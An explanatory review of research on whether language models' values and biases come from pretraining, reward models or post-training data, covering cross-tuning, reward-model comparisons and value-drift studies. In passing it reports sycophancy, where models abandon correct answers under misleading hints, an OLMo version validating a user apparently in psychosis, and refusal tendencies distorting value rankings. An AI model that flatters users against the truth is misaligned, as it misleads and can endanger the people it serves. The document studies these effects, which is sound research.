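Itzhak and colleagues describe the effect of seeds as mild. They assume that pretraining creates a latent bias and that the seed affects only how strongly it shows, so averaging over seeds should recover it. The scores for belief bias are compatible with this assumption. The scores for many other biases support it less, because more than half of the averages over three seeds lie within 0.088 of zero, which Itzhak and colleagues count as neutral.

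The framing effect and belief bias together account for about two fifths of the base effect. The experiment included belief bias partly because the developers' versions of OLMo and T5 had shown opposite patterns on it.

### Did fine-tuning have a fair chance?

The new versions resembled the developers' versions only moderately, even when trained on the same dataset. Averaged over seeds, the correlation between the old and new bias scores was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues take this as a sign that averaging preserves most of the original pattern. The squared correlations are less favorable to that view, since the original scores account for about a quarter of the variation in OLMo's new scores and a third in T5's.

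For T5, the new training had a weaker effect than the developers' training in at least one important case. On valid arguments, the base model's belief bias was −0.03. The developers' full training on Flan raised it to 0.50, but the three LoRA runs on the smaller version of Flan raised it only to between 0.09 and 0.11. If full training would have moved the other biases further too, the experiment underestimates how much instruction data can change a model's biases.

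Itzhak and colleagues also trained the two base models somewhat differently on the same data, keeping most of the settings that each model's developers had used. T5 could learn from at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer, whereas OLMo could take in 2,048 tokens of text at once. T5 made about three passes over the data and OLMo about two. The base effect therefore includes these training differences as well as differences in pretraining text and architecture. T5 uses one part of its network to read the request and another to write the answer, while OLMo uses a single network for both.

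Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed these problems with six models released by other groups. Three were built on Llama-2-7B and three on Mistral-7B, which are similar in size and architecture. Each was fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, using full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by data, similar to the earlier results.

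This is useful support from a second pair of models, but six models are very few. There are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so a random division would match the base models one time in ten. The same group also released all three Mistral models and none of the Llama models, so its training habits might explain part of the resemblance.

### Do other biases follow the base model?

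Most of these biases are not values. A model that changes its answer when "90% survival" becomes "10% mortality" is inconsistent, but the change doesn't show what the model prioritizes. A few tests, such as those for stereotyping and in-group bias, come closer to measuring values. But stereotyping scores were near zero in nearly all of the twelve runs, so they reveal little about where stereotypes come from.

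In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a more sensitive test for stereotypes. They compared the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, such as one saying that Italy is full of lazy people and one saying that it is full of diligent people. The test works on base models because it doesn't require them to follow instructions. In a small version of OLMo 2, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed fairly stable through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training.

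This agrees with the cross-tuning result, although Yahia and colleagues followed models through their existing training instead of swapping data. Their measure may also miss what post-training changes. A model can assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence, as a prediction of what people write, and still not express the stereotype to a user.

Sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of truth, is closer to a value. Researchers can test for it by asking a question that the model can answer correctly, then asking again with a wrong hint, such as "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this and six other kinds of misleading cue in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. In four of five model families, the base model gave in less than 4% as often as the post-trained version. OLMo 2 abandoned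 5.3% of its correct answers before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% after. They concluded that post-training largely shapes this weakness, which seems to contradict the cross-tuning result.

But three months later, three members of the same team, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), showed in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that most base models rarely answer correctly when a question is in chat format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. When the questions were in plain text, base models often gave in. Post-training significantly reduced the rate of giving in for four of the six model families tested this way. In OLMo 2 it raised the rate, but only from 33% to 43%.

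They also fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without misleading hints. In chat format, the model then gave in to such hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. It seems the base model already had this tendency, and learning to behave as an assistant made it appear in chats.

Cross-tuning avoids the problem of base models that fail a test because of its format, since it compares only fine-tuned models.

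### Honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, crossed models and data to study the conflict between honesty and kindness, as when a friend asks how their terrible cake tasted and the truth would hurt them.

They used a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. It assumes that a speaker gives each possible phrase a score and tends to choose the phrase with the highest one. The score is a weighted sum of three terms:

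- The informational term is the logarithm of the probability that the listener, after hearing the phrase, assigns to the speaker's true opinion.
- The social term is the opinion that the listener would infer on average, in stars from one to five, because people like to hear that their work is good.
- The presentational term is higher when the phrase makes the speaker appear to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The model calls this balance φ. It runs from 0, for a speaker who wants to seem purely kind, to 1, for one who wants to seem purely informative.

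An invented example shows how the first two terms compete. Suppose the speaker thinks the cake deserves one star, and leave out the presentational term for now:

| | Listener's probability of one star | Stars the listener infers | Score with weights 0.8 (informational) and 0.2 (social) | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Terrible"** | 70% | 1.3 | **−0.03** | 0.47 | 0.97 |
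| **"Not amazing"** | 35% | 2.3 | −0.38 | **0.63** | 1.63 |
| **"Amazing"** | 1% | 4.8 | −2.72 | 0.10 | **2.92** |

A speaker who cares mostly about information says "terrible", and one who cares mostly about the friend's feelings says "amazing". A speaker who weighs the two equally says the vaguer "not amazing". People do much the same when asked to be both informative and kind. The presentational term can also favour vague phrases, since they make a speaker seem both honest and considerate.

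Murthy and colleagues gave language models 13 short stories about things such as cakes, poems and presentations, with the speaker's true opinion stated in stars, and asked them to choose among eight phrases. They estimated the three weights and φ from these choices. To find out what each phrase would convey to a listener, they asked the same language model whether, for instance, a speaker with the stated opinion thought the cake was "not amazing".

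The training experiment used every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two datasets and two training methods (DPO and PPO). The datasets were UltraFeedback, which contains AI-generated judgements of qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following, and HH-RLHF, which contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Each of the eight combinations began with one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, followed by one pass of DPO or PPO.

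Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did with both datasets and both methods, while Llama gave more weight to how the speaker would appear. The data also had an effect. Both models were more informative after UltraFeedback than after HH-RLHF, and HH-RLHF generally gave them a higher social weight, most clearly with DPO. These effects are in the direction the datasets' content would suggest.

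The largest changes came in the first quarter of the DPO or PPO stage, and the two starting models had not converged by the end. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model may matter more than the dataset or the method. They plot the results as curves and don't calculate shares, so it is unclear how much more it matters. They also appear to have trained each combination only once. Their error bars reflect variation in the test, including three phrasings of the stories, but not variation between seeds.

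The results for φ were weaker evidence for the starting model's influence, because the difference between the starting models largely depended on the training method. With DPO, Qwen's φ rose almost to 1 on both datasets, while Llama's stayed lower. With PPO, all four combinations of model and dataset moved to about 0.7.

The reward model may explain the convergence. In the PPO runs, Murthy and colleagues scored responses for both datasets with a single reward model, ArmoRM, which had been trained partly on both datasets. The UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF runs therefore differed in their requests and in the earlier supervised examples, but not in how new responses were scored. Only the DPO runs used each dataset's own preferences directly for training, so they are the better test of how much those preferences matter.

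The weights also describe only a model's default behavior. In a separate experiment on commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Murthy and colleagues told the models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. The informational weight and φ both fell sharply, and the models shifted further than people do when given the same goals (Murthy and Qian, 2025, *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*). A difference that survives training on new data may therefore still be easy to override with a prompt.

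Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama to the choice of "base model and pretraining data". Their experiment can't establish this, because Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained both starting models to be assistants, and one light pass of further training might not have been enough to undo that.

Repeating the eight runs from the base versions of both models would still not isolate the effect of human-written text. According to the first of the two sycophancy studies, Qwen2.5's developers used earlier, post-trained Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. In that study, Qwen's base model was also the exception among the five families, giving in to misleading cues even more often than its post-trained version.

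## Does the same preference data give reward models the same values?

Murthy and colleagues used ArmoRM, which started out as a Llama model, as the reward model in their PPO runs. Every reward model starts from a base model in this way, and training on preferences may not erase the base model's influence. Christian and colleagues found that reward models descended from Llama and from Gemma score words about achievement and words about relationships differently, even after identical training on the same preferences. Offsetting the difference between one small Llama model and one small Gemma model took about 100,000 preference pairs.

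One reason to expect such differences is that preference data leave many scores open. The developer adjusts the reward model to make

σ(score of the better response − score of the worse response)

large across all the pairs, where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Nothing in this formula fixes the score of a response unlike those in the data. If the pairs are mostly about recipes and computer code, they hardly constrain whether "freedom" should outscore "love", and what the starting model learned earlier can decide it.

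*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed that reward models trained on the same preference data can still disagree. The researchers pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each pretrained model, again changing only the seed. The reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to the training data, but they disagreed on responses less like it, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. So we should expect some disagreement between any two reward models with different origins. It would be more surprising if whole model families differed in their values.

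### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides the method for testing this. A reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. Scoring them all gives a complete ranking, so the search can't miss the highest-scoring one-token answer.

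They did this for ten public reward models, six built from Llama 3 models and four from Gemma 2. Nine were near the top of RewardBench, a leaderboard that ranks reward models by how often they score the better of two responses higher. Two of the ten had the same developer and preference data. The one from Gemma scored variations of "love" highest, and the one from Llama scored variations of "freedom" highest.

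Christian and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked the tokens. Whether the two shared a starting model accounted for 27% of the variation in similarity, but nearly all of this effect disappeared when they added closeness on the leaderboard to the regression. Closeness on the leaderboard was partly another measure of shared origin, because the three large Gemma models held ranks 2, 3 and 5 while the Llama models held ranks 10 to 20. The regression therefore doesn't settle how much origins mattered overall.

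Reward models from the same family can also differ a lot. In a related test with more than 7,000 topics from Wikipedia, ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* highest, while another Llama 3 reward model ranked "Sports bra" highest.

### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) replaced such anecdotes with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern achieving individual goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships with others. Some entries are only stems, which the researchers completed by hand because a computer would have turned "win*" into "winter".

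They scored the nouns on these lists with the same ten reward models, using 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. If a model's scores reflect a value, its ranking of the nouns should reverse between the two kinds of question. But a reward model might score a word highly just because the word is familiar. The 2025 study had found signs of this in seven of the ten models, where common words tended to score higher even as answers to "the worst thing ever".

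When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is between small and medium by the usual convention.

The Llama-based models favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both families therefore had more communion words than agency words.

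A second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it was about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher on one question also did so on the other, so those differences may have more to do with the words than with values.

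The ten public models also differed in size, training data and training method. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

If reward models inherit this difference, the language models they came from should show it too. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions. Each noun is a single token in both vocabularies. Both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions showed the same pattern as the reward models.

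Unlike in the experiment on honesty and kindness, there is evidence that the families already differed before either company began post-training. The study doesn't identify what in pretraining caused the difference.

Post-training did change some answers. In the 2025 study, the most likely answers from Gemma's pretrained models included "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate". None of these ranked near the top for the instruction-tuned Gemma models or the reward models.

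### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between the language models as a reward. They took the formula for the best possible result of KL-penalised training and solved it for the reward:

implicit reward = β × log(*q*/*p*) + a constant

where *p* is the probability of an answer in the first model and *q* its probability in the second. If the first is Gemma and the second is Llama, this is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

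The difficulty is that most tokens are absurd answers with tiny probabilities. One model may make a scrap of code a thousand times more probable than the other does, although neither would ever produce it. To keep such tokens from dominating, Christian and colleagues weighted the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

mixture-weighted log-ratio = ½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*)

These invented probabilities show the effect:

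| Answer | Gemma (*p*) | Llama (*q*) | Plain log-ratio | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Freedom"** | 2% | 30% | 2.71 | 0.43 |
| **"Love"** | 60% | 25% | −0.88 | −0.37 |
| **Scrap of code** | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 6.91 | 0.00 |

The plain log-ratio ranks the scrap of code first, while the weighted version ranks "Freedom" first and "Love" last. Christian and colleagues tested the measure on a known change by fine-tuning Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the fine-tuned model with the original, using the chat format from training, the ten highest-scoring tokens were those ten words.

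They then compared the real instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Of the 85,517 tokens the models share, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above only the pair of asterisks used to make text bold. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, with models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

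The gap between the two words generally grew with model size. Some of this growth may reflect confidence rather than values. The weighting gives higher scores to differences in words a model uses often, and the largest Gemma model seems to put nearly all its probability on "Love".

The weighted log-ratio summarises the language models' probabilities, so it is not separate evidence about reward models. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that rewards calculated from a language model's probabilities tend to generalise worse than those from an ordinary reward model, even when both are trained on the same data. Researchers have to train and test reward models to find out what preference training does to the inherited difference.

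### Training on identical preferences

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using LoRA with identical settings and two passes over the data. The preference data were about 77,000 pairs from Skywork and sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They trained both models on every set, so the design was crossed.

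The Skywork models were saved every 1,000 steps, and each checkpoint was used to score the full vocabulary. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". The rankings of both word groups stabilised about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining between the two models.

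At 16 pairs per step, the first pass over the Skywork data ended near step 4,800, halfway through the run. After that, the models trained only on repeated pairs. The plateau is therefore better evidence that repeating the same preference data made no difference than that adding new data would have made none.

Adding new pairs did narrow the gap between the finished models, and Christian and colleagues estimate that offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Each larger set also meant more training steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more pairs from the effect of more training. The largest set was only an eighth of the about 850,000 pairs in Unified Feedback. Training on all of them would have shown whether the gap stays closed.

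The source of the preferences made little difference, but both datasets are general-purpose, and one that consistently favoured independence over family could have a much larger effect. Christian and colleagues fixed the random seeds and appear to have trained each combination once, so it's hard to tell how much of a small gap comes from seed variation. Full training might also need fewer pairs than LoRA.

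The estimate of 100,000 pairs doesn't hold for every starting model. In an additional experiment, a reward model built from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's did. The gap between it and the others didn't narrow during the Skywork training and may have grown. After training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, it still differed from both the Llama and Gemma reward models.

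The training method may matter as well. Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on a mixture of 632,000 pairs and then on Skywork. But these models were trained with a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that preserves the starting model's ability to write text and may also preserve its values. No comparison without the regulariser exists at that scale, so it's unclear whether ordinary training on that many pairs would leave a gap.

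### From single words to full answers

Rankings of single words can be misleading. After the Skywork training, the Qwen reward model's top-ranked answer to the question about the greatest thing ever was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word common in software licences. Differences between tokenisers, which split text into tokens, can also mislead. The tokens that Llama favoured over Gemma included "Har" and "Friend", which may well be the beginnings of "Harmony" and "Friendship". If so, some of Llama's communion answers don't count as communion words because its tokeniser splits them.

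Christian and colleagues point out that searches for longer answers gave similar results to the single-word tests. Those searches, from the 2025 study, looked for token sequences with very high or low scores and found phrases such as "authentic Love". But the study describes running them on a Gemma-based reward model, so they don't show that the difference from Llama persists in longer answers.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to the leaderboard, provides some evidence from full-length answers. It trained reward models from several starting models on two preference datasets and had them rank eight language models' answers to 977 requests. The reward models tended to rank answers from their own starting model's family slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever dataset they were trained on. This is a preference for a family's way of answering, which may have little to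 do with values.

The same experiments show that preference data can outweigh the starting model when the data bear directly on the trait. Across five starting models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy at recognising factually correct answers was 69% to 75% after training on one dataset and 60% to 63% after training on the other. In mathematics, however, reward models built from Qwen did particularly well, as Qwen itself does. Agency and communion may therefore persist as much because ordinary preference data rarely concern them as because pretraining fixes them deeply.

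*RewardBench 2* also found that earlier post-training affects a reward model's performance. After the same preference training, a reward model built from the Llama 3.1 8B base model averaged 64.9% on the benchmark, while one built from Meta's instruction-tuned version averaged 72.8%. Christian and colleagues' reward models also started from instruction-tuned versions, so some of the difference between them may come from post-training, although part of it was already there in pretraining.

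A developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score may not notice any of this. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that reward models' scores on standard benchmarks were only inconsistently related to how they handled social bias, safety and moral questions.

### Do chatbots inherit values from their reward models?

Christian and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on any of these reward models, so their experiment didn't test whether the bias would carry over to one. They argue, plausibly, that it would, because reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring answers, and the two families differ in which answers score highest. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) goes further and treats the effect on the final systems as a consequence of the reward-model finding.

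In theory, a chatbot would inherit biases from both its starting model and its reward model, because KL-penalised training adds the effect of the reward to the starting model's log-odds of answering "freedom" over "love". A developer who builds both the chatbot and its reward model from Llama could therefore add the same bias twice. A Gemma-based reward model would push the chatbot the other way. The size of the effect would depend on β, and on whether the one-word scores resemble the scores of the longer answers that chatbots usually give.

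Two experiments show that a reward model's origin can affect the language model trained with it, although neither measured values. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts, their reward models disagreed more about its summaries as training went on. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed most. The language model had adapted to the peculiarities of the one reward model used to train it.

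The other experiment, in *RewardBench 2*, used PPO to train an early version of Tulu 3, an open assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its average on a set of ability tests rose from 54.1 to about 60 with good reward models from the Tulu line. With reward models from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, it reached only 54.5 to 56.4, even though those reward models had higher benchmark scores. Tulu and Meta's version share a base model, so here the mismatch came from post-training.

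This gives developers a practical reason to take a chatbot and its reward model from the same model family, but their inherited values would also reinforce each other in that pairing. A researcher could test for this by training two copies of a chatbot, one with a Llama-based reward model and the other with a Gemma-based one, after training both reward models on the same preferences. The different tokenisers make this harder to set up. *RewardBench 2* avoided the problem in its PPO experiments by using only reward models that shared Tulu's tokeniser.

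## How far can different post-training data pull copies of one model apart?

Different post-training data can push two copies of one model to opposite sides of a moral question. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small Llama model on the same pairs of answers about abortion and other disputed topics. They marked the supportive answer in each pair as better for one copy and the opposing answer as better for the other. The first copy became 84 percentage points more likely to support abortion, and the second became 90 points more likely to oppose it.

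The two copies shared a base model, earlier fine-tuning and training answers, so only the labels and chance could have made them differ. But developers rarely train on data like these. They mostly use general-purpose datasets, which usually have smaller effects on a model's values.

### Models pick up opinions from ordinary instruction data

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on each of two instruction datasets, so this part of the study was fully crossed. They used about 256,000 examples from WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and about 47,000 from Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. They trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

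To measure opinions, the researchers asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of eleven topics such as immigration and the death penalty. They adapted the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

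A model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over that topic. Bhatia and colleagues measured how much each probability changed during a stage of training, and how soon it came close to its highest or lowest value.

Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat made it 38 points more likely to be neutral on immigration, and most of this change came in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca instead hardly changed how often it was neutral but made it 15 points more likely to support immigration. The other models showed the same general pattern.

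The copies picked up the stances in their training data. Among the examples related to the eleven topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. A model that learns to imitate answers also picks up any opinions they contain, even if the developer chose the dataset only to teach it to follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning may matter as much in commercial models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Both scored about the same on tests of safety and misaligned behaviour. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed little to those results, but the comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of pretraining, because every version had both. The researchers limit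 their claim to Gemini.

### When preference optimisation changes opinions

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the preference datasets from the experiment on honesty and kindness. They used DPO, PPO and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. They concluded that this stage changed the models' opinions little or not at all.

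In their results, however, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO after training on UltraFeedback. Both increases are larger than the 15-point rise in Llama's support for immigration after training on Alpaca.

Still, there is a good reason to expect small changes from ordinary preference data. DPO adjusts the model to make

σ(β × (gain of the better answer − gain of the worse answer))

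large, where an answer's gain is the rise in its log-probability since DPO began. Suppose that both answers support immigration and the better one is simply clearer. Making supportive answers more probable would raise both gains by about the same amount, so the difference between them would stay the same. DPO would then reward the model for clarity but not for its opinion.

Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance between the two answers the value gap. They found that it was small for most pairs in both datasets. To see what a large gap would do, they had another language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained on these pairs with the labels in each direction. The table shows how far DPO moved two models that had first been fine-tuned on WildChat:

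| | Rise in support when supportive answers were marked better | Rise in opposition when opposing answers were marked better |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3B, abortion** | 84 points | 90 points |
| **Qwen 4B, abortion** | 85 points | 62 points |
| **Llama 3B, immigration** | 53 points | 46 points |
| **Qwen 4B, immigration** | 56 points | 16 points |
| **Llama 3B, average of eleven topics** | 42 points | 49 points |
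| **Qwen 4B, average of eleven topics** | 44 points | 23 points |

The labels made a large difference in both families. The two models moved about equally far towards support, but Llama moved about twice as far towards opposition as Qwen did. This looks like an interaction between model and data, although the study doesn't report repeated runs with different seeds. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens opinions the model already leans towards and only partly instils opposing ones. That fits Qwen's results better than Llama's.

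The averages also include some odd results, such as on racism, where both models became more "supportive" by 17 or 18 points after training on the opposing answers. GPT-4o classified answers by whether they supported "the given topic of racism", and it may have counted some anti-racist answers as support.

PPO barely moved either of these models, and SimPO usually moved them less than DPO did. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to features of the methods themselves, such as PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model. But their learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was twenty times higher for DPO than for the other two methods. This difference may explain some of DPO's greater effect.

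The results for models first fine-tuned on Alpaca also cast doubt on the idea that PPO preserves opinions. When opposing answers were marked better, PPO raised opposition by an average of 36 points, compared with 27 for DPO. The published changes for Llama and Qwen are identical to the last digit on every topic, so at least one set must be a mistake, and it's unclear which model these averages describe.

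### Following one model through every stage

OLMo 3's developers released versions of their 7-billion-parameter model from each stage of training, which let other researchers see when the model's values changed. These were the base model, one fine-tuned on examples of reasoning, one fine-tuned further on ordinary instructions, one trained with DPO and one trained with reinforcement learning.

The researchers gave each version 43,960 requests, each involving an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as protecting intellectual property and helping the user. A language model rated how strongly the answer favoured each value, and the value with the higher rating won. The researchers used the wins and losses to calculate a score for each value, much as chess rating systems do for players. If two values have scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the first should win with probability σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂).

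The ranking of values changed most during instruction fine-tuning and DPO, less during fine-tuning on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had little effect because it used only tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A reward for being agreeable or cautious might have changed the ranking much more.

The two training stages that changed the model most had opposite effects. The base model often went along with harmful requests. Instruction fine-tuning, which included examples written specifically for safety, made the model more cautious. DPO then partly reversed this. In one test, the DPO version had learned to validate the beliefs of a user who seemed to be experiencing psychosis.

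DPO's large effect here seems to conflict with the finding that ordinary preference data barely change a model's opinions. Differences in the preference datasets could explain this, and so could differences in the tests. Many of the OLMo requests were harmful or risky, so a model's ranking of values could change a lot just because it refused fewer of them.

### One habit can look like many values

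For some values in this test, nearly all the answers that most strongly favoured the value were refusals. For example, a model asked to copy a protected work could show the most respect for intellectual property by refusing. A model that learned to refuse more often would therefore score higher on all these values, even if it had learned nothing about any of them in particular.

The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable example answers that were refusals. These scores were often strongly correlated with the value rankings of twelve leading models. Claude models tended to rank values with high refusal scores near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to rank them near the bottom. Much of what looked like a detailed difference in values could therefore be a difference in how readily the models refuse.

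To remove this confound, the researchers built a second test using only requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not refused and example answers that contained no refusals. Changes in the models' values still partly followed the original refusal scores, though less closely. Refusal therefore seems to be part of a broader tendency towards caution that also affects how a model answers ordinary requests.

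A study that finds changes in 100 of 265 values may have found only one or two changes, each measured many times. WildChat's effect on neutrality has a similar explanation. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of its neutral examples, 62% were refusals of some kind and only 38% discussed the topic in a balanced way. A model trained on these examples may have learned to avoid questions about immigration more than it learned moderate views.

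### Training copies on one value at a time

Researchers can make the effect of data easier to see by training each copy on a single value. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 values, such as empathy and honesty, and eight starting models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. They searched four preference datasets for pairs in which only one answer expressed the chosen value. They marked that answer as better, whatever its original label, and trained with DPO and LoRA.

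They then had the models write about political issues and counted how often the answers expressed the chosen value. These are the averages over all 15 values, before and after training:

| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Fully post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 1.4% → 8.8% | 3.0% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 4.3% |
| **OLMo 2 13B** | 1.9% → 5.4% | 2.8% → 4.1% | 2.7% → 3.9% |
| **Mistral Nemo 12B** | 1.6% → 10.5% | Not tested | 2.8% → 4.5% |

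In all three families, the same data moved the base model several times as far as it moved the post-trained versions. This suggests that earlier post-training makes a model harder to change, which matters for the many crossed experiments that start from post-trained models. But the LoRA matrices in this study were very small, and full training might have moved the post-trained models further.

A simple instruction to express the value showed the opposite pattern. It had almost no effect on base models but raised the rate to between 16% and 54% in post-trained ones. Adding the training to the instruction raised the rate in those models by only another three to six percentage points.

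Other values changed along with the chosen one. Models trained and instructed to express creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice also expressed fairness. Training for most positive values, including empathy and honesty, made the models refuse harmful requests more often. Training for deception or violence made them refuse less often, and training for creativity reduced refusals even more. For every chosen value, the models also used more empathetic language and validated the user more, on average across the model families.

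Arora and colleagues measured these side effects by comparing models that had received both the training and the instruction with the original models, which had received neither, so the figures don't show how much the data contributed. In the post-trained models, the instruction had by far the larger effect on the chosen value, so it may also have caused most of the side effects.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training more carefully in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. They first fine-tuned each of four base models from the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 19,748 instruction-following examples. They had already removed any example that a language model judged relevant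 to one of the values, so the models learned to follow instructions without much training on the values under test.

Next, they used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each of 49 values, with 4,000 preference pairs per value and no pair shared between datasets. This fully crossed design produced 196 models. They also made a second set by training copies of the original base models with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 synthetic examples per value.

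The test used 11,188 scenarios in which two of the values called for different actions. Liu and colleagues measured the increase in a value as a share of the largest increase possible, as Domingues and colleagues did for misaligned behaviour. On average, training produced 26% to 42% of the possible increase in the chosen value, depending on the model and method. The training worked in both model families, at both sizes and with both methods.

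Training a model on one value also changed its other values. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the chosen value rose by an average of 17 points on a 100-point scale, while the other values moved up or down by an average of 10. A developer who trains a model to be less preachy may therefore change its behaviour in many other ways.

These side effects were very similar across models. Liu and colleagues listed how training on each value affected every other value, then compared the lists between models. The rank correlations were 0.87 to 0.94 when the training method was the same, and they were nearly as high between OLMo and Qwen as within each family. They fell to 0.58 to 0.69 when DPO was compared with supervised fine-tuning. The two methods used different data, so either the method or the data could explain the drop.

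The high correlations are good evidence that the direction of a value change depends mainly on the training. But some of the agreement may come from values that rise or fall whichever value is chosen, perhaps because all the preference data favour a similar style of answer. The comparison also covers only changes, so it leaves out any differences between the models that existed before this training and remained after it.

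The similarity between two values' written definitions barely predicted how training on one would affect tests of the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. The best method compared patterns of activity inside the model as it produced answers for and against each value, and reached a correlation of 0.45.

One model, Qwen3.6-27B, labelled the preference pairs, wrote the synthetic examples, devised the scenarios and judged the answers. The trained models may therefore have learned Qwen's standard for a trait such as honesty, and scored higher on this test than they would have with another judge.

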